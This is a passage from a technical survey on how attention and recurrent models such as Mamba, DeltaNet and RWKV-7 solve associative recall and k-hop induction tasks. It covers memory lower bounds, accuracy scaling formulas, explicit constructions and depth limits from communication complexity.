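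The additional width cancels the main advantage of these models, which is that they need little computation on long sequences. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a BaseConv layer takes roughly $N d^2$ operations and attention takes roughly $N^2 d$. With $N = 512$, that is about 17 million operations for attention at width 64 and about 134 million for BaseConv at width 512. For this reason, *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023), by the same Stanford group, Hazy Research, argues that researchers should measure the computation a model needs to solve a task instead of the computation per layer.

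To test whether the fixed filters were the cause, Arora and colleagues gave BaseConv filters that depend on the input. In one version, a program compared the token identities and put the spikes at the right distances. This model needed almost the same width at every length, but the program did the matching, so the result shows only that matching was the missing ability. In the other version, the filter came from autocorrelation, which slides the sequence along itself and measures how well it matches at each offset. This model could in principle learn inexact matches. It needed less width than the model with fixed filters but more than attention.

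Both kinds of filter are hard to compute without looking at later tokens, so neither is easy to use in a language model. Arora and colleagues therefore tried the simpler remedy of adding a little attention to a BaseConv model, which also reduced the width the model needed.

Other experiments varied the number of pairs from 8 to 64 at a fixed length of 256. RetNet, a recurrent model that also uses attention within short chunks, needed more width than full attention as the number of pairs grew. Attention limited to a sliding window of the last 32 tokens did well with up to 16 pairs, which fill 32 positions, and did worse with more. With a window of 8, it did badly at every setting. Attention within separate blocks also did badly, since the first tokens of a block can attend to very few others.

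These results date from December 2023, and the recurrent models now in use are newer. Arora and colleagues note that RetNet is a special case of Mamba, which had just appeared, but their experiments didn't include Mamba.

### How newer recurrent models store the pairs

Newer recurrent models can use a method close to attention's. If attention skips the softmax, the exponential step that turns scores into weights, it adds up the values $v_i$ in proportion to the match between the query $q$ and each key $k_i$. The order of multiplication can then change:

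$$\sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q$$

The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so a recurrent model can build it up one pair at a time and multiply it by each query later. This is linear attention, and its state stays the same size however many pairs the model has read.

Koren and colleagues found that Mamba learns a version of this. Mamba's short convolution joins each token with the one before it, which does the work of attention's first layer. In a simplified Mamba, with all multipliers equal to 1 and the gates removed, the state and the output are

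$$h_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau\, x_{\tau-1}^\top, \qquad h_t\, x_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau\, (x_{\tau-1} \cdot x_t)$$

At the last K of the example, the product $x_{\tau-1} \cdot x_t$ is zero except at $\tau = 2$, where the preceding token was K. The output is therefore $x_2$, the vector for 3. Koren and colleagues checked that trained models work this way by translating the state back into tokens. The resulting table closely matched the pairs in the sequence.

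The filter here is fixed and has the same weight at every distance, so recall doesn't require multipliers that depend on the token. This fits Huang and colleagues' proof that even S4D can solve MQAR with a short convolution and a gate. The advantage over the 2023 gated convolutions comes from the state, which holds the product of every entry of the key with every entry of the value instead of one number per dimension.

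Without the softmax, partial matches still affect the answer. If the vectors have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, the vectors for different keys overlap a little, so every stored pair adds a small error to every answer. These errors determine how much memory a given number of pairs requires.

### How newer recurrent models score

*Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used the same data generator to compare recent two-layer models, trained on sequences of up to 256 tokens and 64 pairs. At that size, Mamba-2 scored 76.1% with width 64 and 99.3% with width 128. The gated convolutions had needed twice that width for 256 tokens in 2023, but the comparison between the two years is loose because the training data and the number of pairs differed.

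Dowling and colleagues also tested the models on longer sequences with more pairs than in training. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs and includes their own design, the Bayesian Layer, which tracks the uncertainty of each part of its memory. RWKV-7 is a successor to the RWKV model in the 2023 experiment.

| Model | 512 tokens, 128 pairs, width 256 | 1,024 tokens, 256 pairs, width 64 | 1,024 tokens, 256 pairs, width 128 | 1,024 tokens, 256 pairs, width 256 |
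|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 99.4% | 9.8% | 45.6% | 84.3% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.9% | 8.9% | 41.9% | 86.6% |
| RWKV-7 | 100.0% | 6.5% | 56.5% | 93.7% |
| Bayesian Layer | 100.0% | 12.1% | 69.1% | 94.4% |
| Attention | 98.5% | 4.9% | 50.4% | 59.1% |

At width 256, every recurrent model beat attention on sequences four times as long as those in training. Attention can't have run out of memory, because it keeps a vector for every token. It probably learned scores that were sharp enough for 256 tokens but not for 1,024, the same dilution that Chiang and Cholak found on the first-token task. Training also stopped as soon as a model reached 99% on validation data, so it had little chance to sharpen the scores further. The result is therefore about length generalization and doesn't contradict the finding that attention solves MQAR at a constant width when trained on the test lengths.

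For the recurrent models, the longer sequences test memory and length generalization together, since the number of pairs grows with the length. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) also tests the two together. Mamba-2, RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet were trained on 512-token sequences with 128 pairs, and all of them scored at least 99% at that length. At the longest test length, they scored between 6% and 42%, depending on the model and its settings.

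Lindqvist and Orvieto tested models on the same number of pairs as in training. With a width of 64, ordinary attention solved every setting, while six kinds of linear attention eventually recalled similar numbers of pairs but learned at different speeds. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet, which don't let the whole state fade over time, did best on the harder settings. The versions that can fade the state learned more slowly and approached them only late in training. A short training run can therefore make these models look less capable than they are, and the 2023 experiment used half as many passes through the data.

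Some newer versions of linear attention come close to ordinary attention on the 2023 settings. *ZeroS* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the part of the attention weights that is the same for all tokens, which allows negative weights. The resulting model performed comparably to ordinary attention in most combinations of width, length and number of pairs.

The models still differ on larger tests. In *Kernelized Linear Attention*, the better of two gated versions with width 128 scored 99.9% on 256 pairs and 57.2% on 1,024. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested a single layer with a state as large as that of a layer in their language models, which have about 340 million parameters. They gradually raised the number of pairs during training to 4,096, in about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them and plain linear attention 3,018.

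## How much memory recall requires

A recurrent model can fail at recall because its state is too small or because training hasn't found a good way to use the state. Counting the bits the task requires helps separate these causes, since it gives a minimum state size below which training can't fix the failure.

The Alice and Bob argument from index lookup also applies here, with keys in place of positions. Any of the K listed keys may come next, so the state has to contain all K values. If each value is one of $V_v$ tokens, chosen at random, the state needs at least

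$$K \log_2 V_v$$

bits. The 2023 MQAR data have 4,096 possible values, or 12 bits per value, so 64 pairs need 768 bits. Twenty-four numbers of 32 bits would hold them. Two pairs with 128 possible values need 14 bits, less than half of one such number.

Koren and colleagues prove a version of this bound that allows for mistakes. If a model has a state of $S$ numbers with $p$ bits each and answers correctly with probability $1-\delta$, then

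$$pS \ge (1-\delta)\, K \log_2 V_v - 1$$

For 64 pairs and 90% accuracy, this gives 690 bits. The proof assumes nothing about the update rule, so it covers GRUs, Mamba and linear attention. The bound doesn't include storage for the keys. A plain list of the pairs, including the 12-bit keys, would take 1,536 bits, but the bound doesn't rule out a scheme that stores the values without listing the keys.

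Trained models have far larger states than this minimum. In one experiment by Koren and colleagues, a one-layer Mamba with width 64 and 16 state components per entry learned to perfectly recall 16 pairs, where each value was one of 64 possibilities. The 16 values carry 96 bits in total, which fit into three 32-bit numbers, but the model's state had at least 1,024 numbers.

### Storing pairs in a compressed table

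Linear attention and a simplified Mamba both store the pairs in a matrix. In the simplest case, this matrix is a table with a column for each possible key and a row for each possible value. Each pair puts a 1 in the cell for its key and value, and a query reads the column for its key. Koren and colleagues prove that this gives perfect recall on every list. But with 8,192 tokens, each with its own row and column, the table has 67 million cells, nearly all empty.

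Mamba can shrink the table by encoding each value as $d$ numbers and each key as $m$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width and $m$ is the number of state components per entry. The table then has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, and every key-value pair affects every cell. Mamba's actual state is twice as large because its vectors also carry a copy of the preceding token, but that half doesn't help with recall.

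Because such short codes overlap, a query also returns part of the values stored with other keys. Suppose the keys a, b and c have the codes ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1). The dot product of a's code with itself is 1, with b's code ½, and with c's code 0. A query for a therefore returns the code of a's value plus half the code of b's value. The output layer compares this mixture with the code of every token. If the value codes are perpendicular, a's value scores 1 and b's scores ½, so the model still answers correctly.

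In general, a query $q$ gives each token $w$ the score

$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} (c_w \cdot c_{v_i})\,(k_q \cdot k_i)$$

where $c$ stands for a value code and $k$ for a key code. Two random codes of $m$ numbers typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size, and two codes of $d$ numbers about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A pair that has nothing to do with the query or with $w$ therefore adds about $1/\sqrt{dm}$ to the score. These additions have random signs and largely cancel, so K of them add up to about $\sqrt{K/(dm)}$.

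Koren and colleagues had to translate the columns as well as the rows to turn the states of trained models back into tokens. The models had therefore spread each pair over the whole table instead of giving each key its own column.

They also removed parts of a one-layer Mamba to find which ones recall depends on. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they fixed the multipliers at 1 and removed the gate and the activation function. When they removed the short convolution, accuracy fell to 6%, the chance of guessing correctly among the 16 listed values.

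### Three one-layer constructions

Huang and colleagues worked out by hand how large a one-layer model has to be for MQAR. In their version, the list contains every possible key, so K is the number of pairs and also the number of different keys. The values come from a vocabulary of size V. Their constructions need these sizes, up to constant factors:

| Recurrence | Width $d$ | State components per entry $m$ | How the model keeps pairs apart |
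|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | $K \log V$ | 1 | A separate block of the vector for each key |
| Mamba | $K + \log V$ | $K$ | A separate column of the state for each key |
| Mamba-2 | $\log K + \log V$ | $\log K$ | Nearly perpendicular key codes |

S4D's recurrence treats all tokens alike, so the convolution and the gate have to match keys with values. With two keys and three values, the vector has two blocks of three entries. The second key has the code 000 111, and the first value has the code 100 100. The convolution adds them to get 100 211. Subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero leaves 000 100, which stands for "second key, first value". The convolution weights the earlier token differently from the later one, so a value followed by a key produces only zeros. The recurrence adds up the resulting vectors with a multiplier of 1. At the query, the gate sets every block to zero except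 the one for the queried key.

In the Mamba construction, the key selects the column where the model writes the value, and the query selects the same column for reading. One convolution feeds every part of the layer, so keys and values must share a vector, and the keys take up K of its dimensions.

Mamba-2 has three separate convolutions. One delays the sequence by a token, so the preceding key can select where to write. The other two pass the current token through unchanged. The model can therefore use short codes for keys as well as values.

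A construction with narrower vectors can have a larger state. The S4D construction has the widest vectors, but its whole state has only about $K \log V$ numbers, which grows at the same rate as the bit count. The Mamba construction needs about $K^2 + K \log V$ numbers.

To check these sizes, Huang and colleagues trained models on sequences of 100 tokens with 4 to 32 keys and 128 values, and reported the best of seven runs. The calculated widths separated the models that reached 100% accuracy from the others reasonably well. S4D needed the largest widths and Mamba-2 the smallest. They tried widths up to 256 for S4D, 64 for Mamba and about 8 for Mamba-2.

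The experiment barely tests whether Mamba-2 can solve the task with $\log K$ columns. Huang and colleagues gave it $8 \ln K$ columns, which is 11 for 4 keys, 17 for 8 keys, 22 for 16 keys and 28 for 32 keys. Every key could have had its own column except in the 32-key setting, where the model had slightly fewer columns than keys.

### A formula for recall accuracy

Koren and colleagues turned the noise estimate into a prediction of accuracy for a simplified Mamba without gates, activation functions or normalization. The correct token has a score of 1 plus noise, and every other token has a score of noise alone. The variance of the noise is

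$$\sigma^2 = \frac{aK}{dm} + \frac{1}{d}$$

The first term comes from the other pairs. The second comes from the matching pair, because the code of the correct value overlaps slightly with the codes of other tokens. Adding columns reduces only the first term.

The correct token has to beat every other token in a vocabulary of V. The largest of V random normal numbers is typically about $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ standard deviations above the mean. The model is therefore right if $1 + \sigma Z > \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln V}$, where $Z$ is a random normal number, and the probability of this is

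$$P(\text{correct}) \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{dm}{aK + m}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a random normal number is below $x$.

The constant $a$ is 1 for recall with a single query and about 5/4 for MQAR with sequences of length $4K$. It is larger for MQAR because random padding sometimes looks like a new pair. About a quarter of the adjacent token pairs in the query section are a key followed by a value, and the model stores these pairs too. By the middle of that section, it has stored about $K/4$ additional pairs.

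With random codes for all tokens, $a$ would be about 3 for MQAR, because the model would also store values followed by keys and other useless combinations. Training reduces this noise by placing the codes for keys and values in orthogonal subspaces, so that only combinations of a key and the value after it affect the answer.

For example, take 16 pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, width 64 and 16 columns. The variance is $20/1024 + 1/64 = 0.035$, so the standard deviation is 0.19. The highest score among the wrong tokens is typically $3.72 \times 0.19 = 0.70$, which is 1.6 standard deviations below 1. The predicted accuracy is therefore 95%. Other sizes give:

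| Width $d$ | Columns $m$ | Cells in the table | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 256 | 24% |
| 32 | 16 | 512 | 52% |
| 64 | 8 | 512 | 71% |
| 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 95% |
| 64 | 32 | 2,048 | 99% |

At 512 cells, the wider table does better than the one with more columns because of the $1/d$ term.

When lists are much longer than the number of columns, the formula implies that $dm$ must grow in proportion to $K \log V$ to reach a given accuracy. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the number of cells needed, while raising the vocabulary from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens multiplies it by only about 1.6.

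The lower bound on the state grows in the same way as the scaling law, so a recurrent model with a fixed number of bits per number can improve on the law by at most a constant factor, though that factor is large. With 1,024 tokens, half of them values, the law requires about 14 cells per pair for 50% accuracy on single queries. At 32 bits per cell, that is about 444 bits per pair, while a value carries only 9 bits. Storing the cells at lower precision might reduce the difference.

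### How well trained models follow the formula

Koren and colleagues trained one-layer models with many combinations of width and state size and kept the best run for each. The simplified Mamba's accuracy was close to the predicted curve, both for single queries and for MQAR. A full Mamba followed a curve of the same shape, but only with $a$ set to 5/8 to fit the data. Gates and activation functions thus reduce the noise by a constant factor that the theory doesn't explain.

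The formula predicts 98.7% accuracy for the version of Mamba with parts removed, tested with 16 pairs, 128 tokens, width 64 and 16 columns, and the model scored 100%. A small underestimate is expected because the term $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ overstates the highest wrong score. For 1,024 tokens, a correction that Koren and colleagues also derive lowers this term from 3.7 to 3.1 standard deviations. The predictions are therefore least reliable in the middle of the range, where a small shift changes the accuracy most.

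Further tests used larger problems, with 250 to 1,000 pairs and vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, on a simplified model with 150 rows and 75 columns. Accuracy fell faster with vocabulary size than the formula predicts. Measured in standard deviations, the effect of a larger vocabulary was 1.18 to 1.56 times the predicted effect.

Additional layers work like additional columns. Each layer can run its own recall with different key codes and add its result to those of the layers below, so the noise partly cancels. In one MQAR setting, accuracy was about 38% for one layer with 12 columns, two layers with 6 each, three with 4 each and four with 3 each. Splitting the state into several heads, as Mamba-2 allows, helps only if each head has its own codes for both keys and queries. In practice, Mamba-2's heads share these codes, and recall is no better than with one head.

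### Guarantees for every list

The formula gives an average over random lists. Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that their constructions solve the task exactly for any input. Their S4D and Mamba constructions keep the keys in separate blocks or columns, so a query picks up nothing from the other pairs. Only the value codes overlap, and this overlap doesn't grow with list length.

The Mamba-2 construction compresses the keys as well, so every pair other than the queried one adds some error to the answer. Huang and colleagues use a lemma that limits the overlap between any two codes to a fixed size $\varepsilon$, but the errors from many overlaps can add up. If all K errors point in the same direction, the total can reach about $K\varepsilon^2$. To keep the total small on every list, the codes have to get longer as K grows.

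Counting bits also shows that the logarithmic sizes can be enough for long lists only if their constant factors, or the bits per number, grow with the list. For a million keys, $8 \ln K$ gives 111 columns, and the width would be 149 if both of its logarithms also had a factor of 8. At 32 bits per number, the state would then hold about 530,000 bits, but a million values from a vocabulary of 128 require 7 million.

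Koren and colleagues show that answers are guaranteed to be correct on every list if the square root of $dm$, rather than $dm$ itself, grows in proportion to $K \log V$. For 16 pairs and 1,024 tokens, a table with equal numbers of rows and columns would need about 5,000 of each to meet this condition. A table with a row and a column for every token needs only 1,024 of each, so the guarantee is not useful in practice at this size. The formula predicts 99% accuracy with 64 rows and 32 columns, because the traces almost never all point in the same direction.

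The Mamba constructions by Huang and colleagues need at least as many columns as there are possible keys. But Koren and colleagues trained a one-layer Mamba with 32 columns and width 64 that solved MQAR perfectly with 512 possible keys. Huang and colleagues don't claim that their constructions are the only solutions. Their experiment never had more possible keys than listed pairs, so short key codes would have helped little.

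### Overwriting and interference

A table that only adds can't replace a value. Koren and colleagues tested this with lists in which each key occurred several times with different values, and the model had to return the latest value. A one-layer simplified Mamba was right about half the time with two values per key and a third of the time with three, the same as guessing among the stored values. A two-layer model with the same total number of columns did better. Its first layer can read the stored value, and its second can add the difference between the new value and the old one.

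A single DeltaNet layer can make this correction because it subtracts the stored value before it writes the new one. But the write still affects the answers for other keys. Dowling and colleagues measure this interference as the change in another key's answer divided by the change in the written key's answer. In DeltaNet and linear attention, this ratio equals the overlap between the two key codes. With an overlap of 0.77, a write for key A changes the answer for key B by 77% as much as it changes the answer for key A.

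Their Bayesian Layer also stores how certain each direction of the memory is. After several writes for key B, the layer treats directions near B's code as certain, so the next write for A mostly avoids them. In their example, this lowers the ratio from 0.77 to about 0.25. The certainties are stored in a second table, which has as many rows and columns as the key code has entries, so a Bayesian Layer has a larger state than a DeltaNet with codes of the same length.

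### Putting the question first

All these counts assume that the list comes before the queries. A recurrent model needs far less memory if the query comes first, as in index lookup. With the 2023 vocabulary, 24 bits are enough to store the key and its value, however long the list is.

In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) study this effect with a problem called set disjointness, in which a model reads a set A and then a set B and decides whether they share any element. They prove that this problem is essentially equivalent to recall, with the listed keys as A and the queries as B. A recurrent model has to store A before it sees B, so it needs less memory if the smaller set comes first.

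One experiment tested Based, a recurrent model that combines linear attention with gated convolutions, on finding the element that two sets share. The sets had up to 1,024 elements from a vocabulary of 2,048. The model was more accurate when the shorter set came first, and the difference tended to be larger when the model's state was smaller. The order mattered less for a version that can also use later tokens.

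If the whole input appears twice, the order of the two sets matters much less. After the first reading, the model can keep the smaller set in its state and compare the other set with it during the second. Arora and colleagues prove that the memory a recurrent model needs then grows with the size of the smaller set instead of the larger one, and they construct a variant of Based that achieves this. Repeating the input doesn't help gated convolutions such as H3, whose lower bound still grows with the length of the input.

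They also applied the idea to 16 pretrained recurrent language models by repeating both the text and the question in the prompt. Accuracy rose by an average of 11 points across six tasks that depend on finding facts in a text. The largest Mamba-2 model improved from 48.9% to 58.8%. A transformer improved by a similar amount, from 47.8% to 57.8%, even though it doesn't have to compress the text into a fixed-size state, so limited memory can't explain the whole gain. Like a recurrent model, a transformer reads from left to right, so it processes the text without knowing the question unless the text appears again.

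### State size without a limit on precision

Like the bound for index lookup, the bit count holds only for numbers of limited precision. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) proves a limit on the number of state components that holds at any precision. In its regression task, the model receives random input vectors and noisy responses, each of which depends linearly on one of the inputs, and has to predict the next response.

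In one version of the recall task, the content of the sequence determines which earlier input the next response depends on, so the model has to look it up. Softmax attention can select that input from the tokens it has kept. A state-space model with token-dependent multipliers has to store all the candidates separately in its state, and it needs an exponentially larger width to keep its accumulated error growing as slowly as attention's. When position determines the right input instead, state-space models reach the same error rate with less memory. The proofs cover models whose multipliers depend on the tokens only in the first layer. They compare widths and don't count the memory that attention needs to keep every token in its window.

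Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024), in *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that two layers of fixed convolutions, with feedforward networks between them, can solve recall with one query. The number of parameters they need grows only as a power of the logarithm of the vocabulary size and doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

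Their result concerns parameters, not memory, so there is no contradiction. Each convolution covers a window as long as the whole list, so the model can access every pair directly and doesn't have to compress the list into a small state. The guarantee is also far from practical sizes, because its logarithmic factor is raised to the thirteenth power, and $(\ln 8{,}192)^{13}$ is more than two trillion.

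## k-hop: following a chain of earlier tokens

To answer a k-hop query, the model has to complete a chain of k lookups, each starting from the result of the previous one, whereas associative recall takes one lookup.

### The definition on a short sequence

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, define the task with a function that gives the position just after the latest earlier occurrence of the current token:

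$$\text{find}(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : x_{j-1} = x_i\,\}$$

If the token hasn't occurred before, find(i) is 0 and the answer is blank. The 1-hop answer at position $i$ is the token at position find(i). For the k-hop answer, the model applies the function k times:

$$\text{hop}_k(i) = x_{\text{find}^k(i)}, \qquad \text{find}^k(i) = \text{find}\big(\text{find}^{k-1}(i)\big)$$

For the sequence 2 1 3 2 4 3 2 4, the answers are:

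| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1-hop answer | blank | blank | blank | 1 | blank | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2-hop answer | blank | blank | blank | blank | blank | 1 | blank | 2 |
| 3-hop answer | blank | blank | blank | blank | blank | blank | blank | 1 |

The last column starts from the 4 at position 8. The latest earlier 4 is at position 5, so the first lookup lands on the 3 at position 6. The latest 3 before position 6 is at position 3, so the second lookup lands on the 2 at position 4. The latest 2 before position 4 is at position 1, so the third lookup lands on the 1 at position 2. A fourth lookup finds nothing, because there is no 1 before position 2.

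Each lookup searches only the tokens before the position that the previous lookup found. A model that searched the whole sequence every time would go from the 3 at position 6 to the 2 at position 7 and then to the 4 at position 8, and would get the 3-hop answer wrong.

1-hop differs from multi-query associative recall (MQAR) in that the model answers at every position, and a token can occur many times with different successors, of which only the latest counts. A recurrent model therefore has to overwrite old entries, which it can't do if it only adds entries to a table. Huang and colleagues prove that one-layer Mamba models whose size doesn't depend on sequence length can solve 1-hop. They also find that changing how the token sets the multipliers improves Mamba's results on the task.

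### Why one hop takes two attention layers

Attention solves 1-hop in the same two steps as MQAR. After the first layer, position 6 holds "3, preceded by 4". In the second layer, the 4 at position 8 attends to position 6 and copies the 3. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, without feedforward layers.

The second layer must also give the latest match the highest score. The token at position 7 is 2, and positions 2 and 5 both follow a 2. Sanford and colleagues give each token its own arc of a circle and place the positions in order along it. The query from position 7 points to place 7 on the arc for 2, and the keys of positions 2 and 5 lie at places 2 and 5 on that arc. Position 5 is closer, so it gets the higher score, provided the arcs of different tokens are far enough apart.

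A single layer can't easily do this, because the attention weight on a position depends on the query and the token at that position, but not on the neighboring token. In the first layer, position 6 holds only "3". Attention can find the 4 at position 5, but copying from there returns 4.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) turns this into a proof with the Alice and Bob argument from index lookup, in which Bob needs one of Alice's M bits. Alice and Bob build a sequence of pairs. The second token of each pair is one of Alice's bits, and the first is a question mark in the pair Bob selects and 0 in all others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the 1-hop answer there is the bit Bob wants.

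In one attention layer, each head's output is one sum over positions divided by another, and every term in these sums involves a single token. Alice can add up the terms for her tokens without knowing which pair Bob selected. She sends him the totals, and he adds his own terms and computes the answer. With $h$ heads, $m$ numbers per vector and $p$ bits per number, her message has about $hmp$ bits. It must have at least M bits, so $hmp$ must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. With two layers, a fixed width is enough, and the number of bits per number only needs to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length.

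The proof uses a vocabulary of three tokens. A recurrent model can easily solve 1-hop with three tokens, because it only has to remember which token last followed each of them.

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that a single attention layer with $k$ heads and no feedforward part can't solve (k+1)-hop, however wide its vectors or precise its numbers. The same argument shows that $k$ heads can't compute the parity of $k+1$ bits. When the heads' outputs are written as fractions over a common denominator, each term in the numerator is a product of $k$ factors that each depend on one token. Each term therefore leaves out at least one of the $k+1$ bits, and its contributions to the two possible answers cancel.

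### Doubling the distance with each layer

Sanford and colleagues' transformer follows the chains from all positions at once, so it can make k hops with far fewer layers than the obvious method, which uses one layer per hop.

After two layers, every position holds a pointer, the value of find(i). In the third layer, each position looks up the place its pointer names and copies the pointer it finds there. This gives the position two hops back. The fourth layer does the same with the two-hop pointers and reaches four hops:

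$$\text{find}^{2r}(i) = \text{find}^{r}\big(\text{find}^{r}(i)\big)$$

In the example, the positions hold:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| After layer 1: previous token | none | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| After layer 2: one-hop pointer | none | none | none | 2 | none | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| After layer 3: two-hop pointer | none | none | none | none | none | 2 | none | 4 |

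Position 8 points to position 6, which points to position 4. In the third layer, position 8 copies the 4, and the token at position 4 is the 2-hop answer, 2. For an odd number of hops, the model combines pointers of different lengths. To get the 3-hop answer, position 8 reads the one-hop pointer 2 from position 4 in a fourth layer, and the token at position 2 is the answer, 1.

With L layers, doubling covers $2^{L-2}$ hops, so six layers are enough for 16 hops. The construction needs one head per layer and a fixed width, and it works for vocabularies as large as the sequence length. The numbers need more bits as the sequence grows, since each position needs a distinct pointer value.

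Sanford and colleagues give the number of layers as $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$, which matches these steps when k is a power of two. For other values of k, plain doubling takes one more layer. At k = 3, the formula gives three layers, but a position doesn't have the location of its second hop until the end of the third layer, so plain doubling needs a fourth layer for the last hop.

Doubling works because attention can reach any earlier position in one step. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) shows that a substitute that needs less computation than full attention can keep this ability. Its model also solves k-hop with depth proportional to $\log k$ and width that grows more slowly than the sequence length.

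### Whether fewer layers could work

Sanford and colleagues show that k-hop needs a number of layers that grows with $\log k$ if a conjecture about distributed computing is true. Nobody has proved this without assuming the conjecture. The conjecture is that many machines with small memories, exchanging messages in rounds, need a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell one cycle through $N$ points from two separate cycles through $N/2$ points each.

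Machines of this kind can simulate a transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds. A k-hop sequence can also encode the cycles, using nine tokens per edge. Two hops follow one edge, and repeating the list of edges $k/2$ times ensures that the next edge always occurs further back. After k hops, the chain returns to its starting point only if there are two cycles. A transformer that solved k-hop with too few layers would therefore solve the cycle problem faster than the conjecture allows. The argument covers models whose width times number of heads is smaller than k, and values of k up to about the square root of the sequence length.

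Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a depth limit without relying on a conjecture, but for a different task, in which the model must compose L functions, each given as a table in the sequence. They show that a model with L layers must be large to do this, while a small model can do it with L + 1 layers. Doubling doesn't help here because each function also takes an input from the question at the end of the sequence. Positions in the earlier tables have no access to that input, so they can't compute their next step.

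The limit has little bearing on models of realistic size. It rules out models whose product of heads, width and precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is the sequence length and $L$ is the number of layers. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so for a million tokens the bound is about 1.06.

A transformer can also write out intermediate results instead of using more layers, but it loses the benefit of doubling. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens before its answer, unless its size grows in proportion to $N/k^6$. They also prove that a number of tokens proportional to k is enough.

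### Pointer chasing and the bound for recurrent models

For recurrent models, Sanford and colleagues prove a limit that doesn't depend on a conjecture. A model with L layers and $m$ bits of state per layer can solve k-hop on sequences of length $N$ only if

$$L \ge k \quad\text{or}\quad m = \Omega\!\left(\frac{N}{k^6}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". The proof places no restriction on how a layer updates its state, so it covers GRUs, LSTMs and Mamba.

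The bound comes from pointer chasing, a communication problem. In the two-person version, Alice and Bob each have a table that maps every number from 1 to $n$ to a number in the same range. They start at 1 and take turns applying their tables. If Alice speaks first, she sends the result of the first step, Bob sends the result of the second, and so on, with one number per message. If they have one message fewer than there are steps, they have to send far more bits. For $k$ steps, *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) proves that they then need at least on the order of $n/k + k$ bits in total, which closes most of a gap left by decades of earlier work.

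Sanford and colleagues use a version with k people who each hold one table. The people speak in a fixed order, and the person whose table comes first in the chain speaks last. In the first round, the others don't know which of their entries will matter, and the last speaker announces the first step. In the second round, the owner of the next table can announce the second step. After k rounds, everyone knows the end of the chain. Sepehr Assadi and Vishvajeet N proved that with fewer rounds, the messages must be at least of order $q/k^5$ bits long, where $q$ is the number of entries per table.

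A k-hop sequence can contain the same tables. For example, a sequence with two tables of two entries each could be 3 5 4 6, then 1 4 2 3, then the query 1. The second table sends 1 to 4, and the first sends 4 to 6, so the 2-hop answer is 6. When a recurrent layer reads the sequence, the state it carries from one table to the next corresponds to a message, and each layer corresponds to a round. The k tables fill the sequence, so $q$ is about $N/2k$, and $q/k^5$ becomes $N/k^6$.

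### Why k recurrent layers are not enough

A direct count shows that no model that reads the sequence once from left to right can solve the task with k narrow layers, although the theorem might suggest that a recurrent model could. In the pointer-chasing game, the owner of the first table in the sequence learns in round two what others said in round one, but in a recurrent model, later tokens never affect what a layer computes at earlier ones, however many layers there are.

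Suppose each entry of the first table leads to one of two final tokens. In the Alice and Bob argument, Alice now has this table, and Bob has the other tables and the query. He can choose a query that ends the chain at any entry of Alice's table, so the states of all L layers must together contain all $q$ bits:

$$L\,m \ge \left\lfloor \frac{N}{2k} \right\rfloor$$

For 100,000 tokens and k = 5, this requires 10,000 bits in total, while $N/k^6$ is about 6. The count also applies to models with k or more layers. Depth can still help models in which every layer sees the whole sequence, such as linear attention that isn't restricted to earlier tokens. Sanford and colleagues prove a similar bound for those models, which need either at least k layers or a large size.

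### A small vocabulary keeps the memory small

The proof assumes a vocabulary of $2q + 2$ tokens, or about $N/k$, which is about 20,000 for a sequence of 100,000 tokens and $k = 5$. If the vocabulary stays small as the sequence grows, a recurrent model can solve k-hop at any length with a fixed amount of memory.

This follows from the definition. The first hop from position $i$ lands on find(i), so the k-hop answer at $i$ is the (k−1)-hop answer at find(i). That position lies just after the latest earlier occurrence of the current token. For each token in the vocabulary, the model can therefore keep a row of k entries for the position after its latest occurrence. The row contains the token at that position and its answers for 1 to k−1 hops. In the example with k = 3, these are the rows before the model reads the final 4:

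| Token | Position after its latest occurrence | Token there | 1-hop answer there | 2-hop answer there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | blank | blank |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | blank | blank |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 | blank |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

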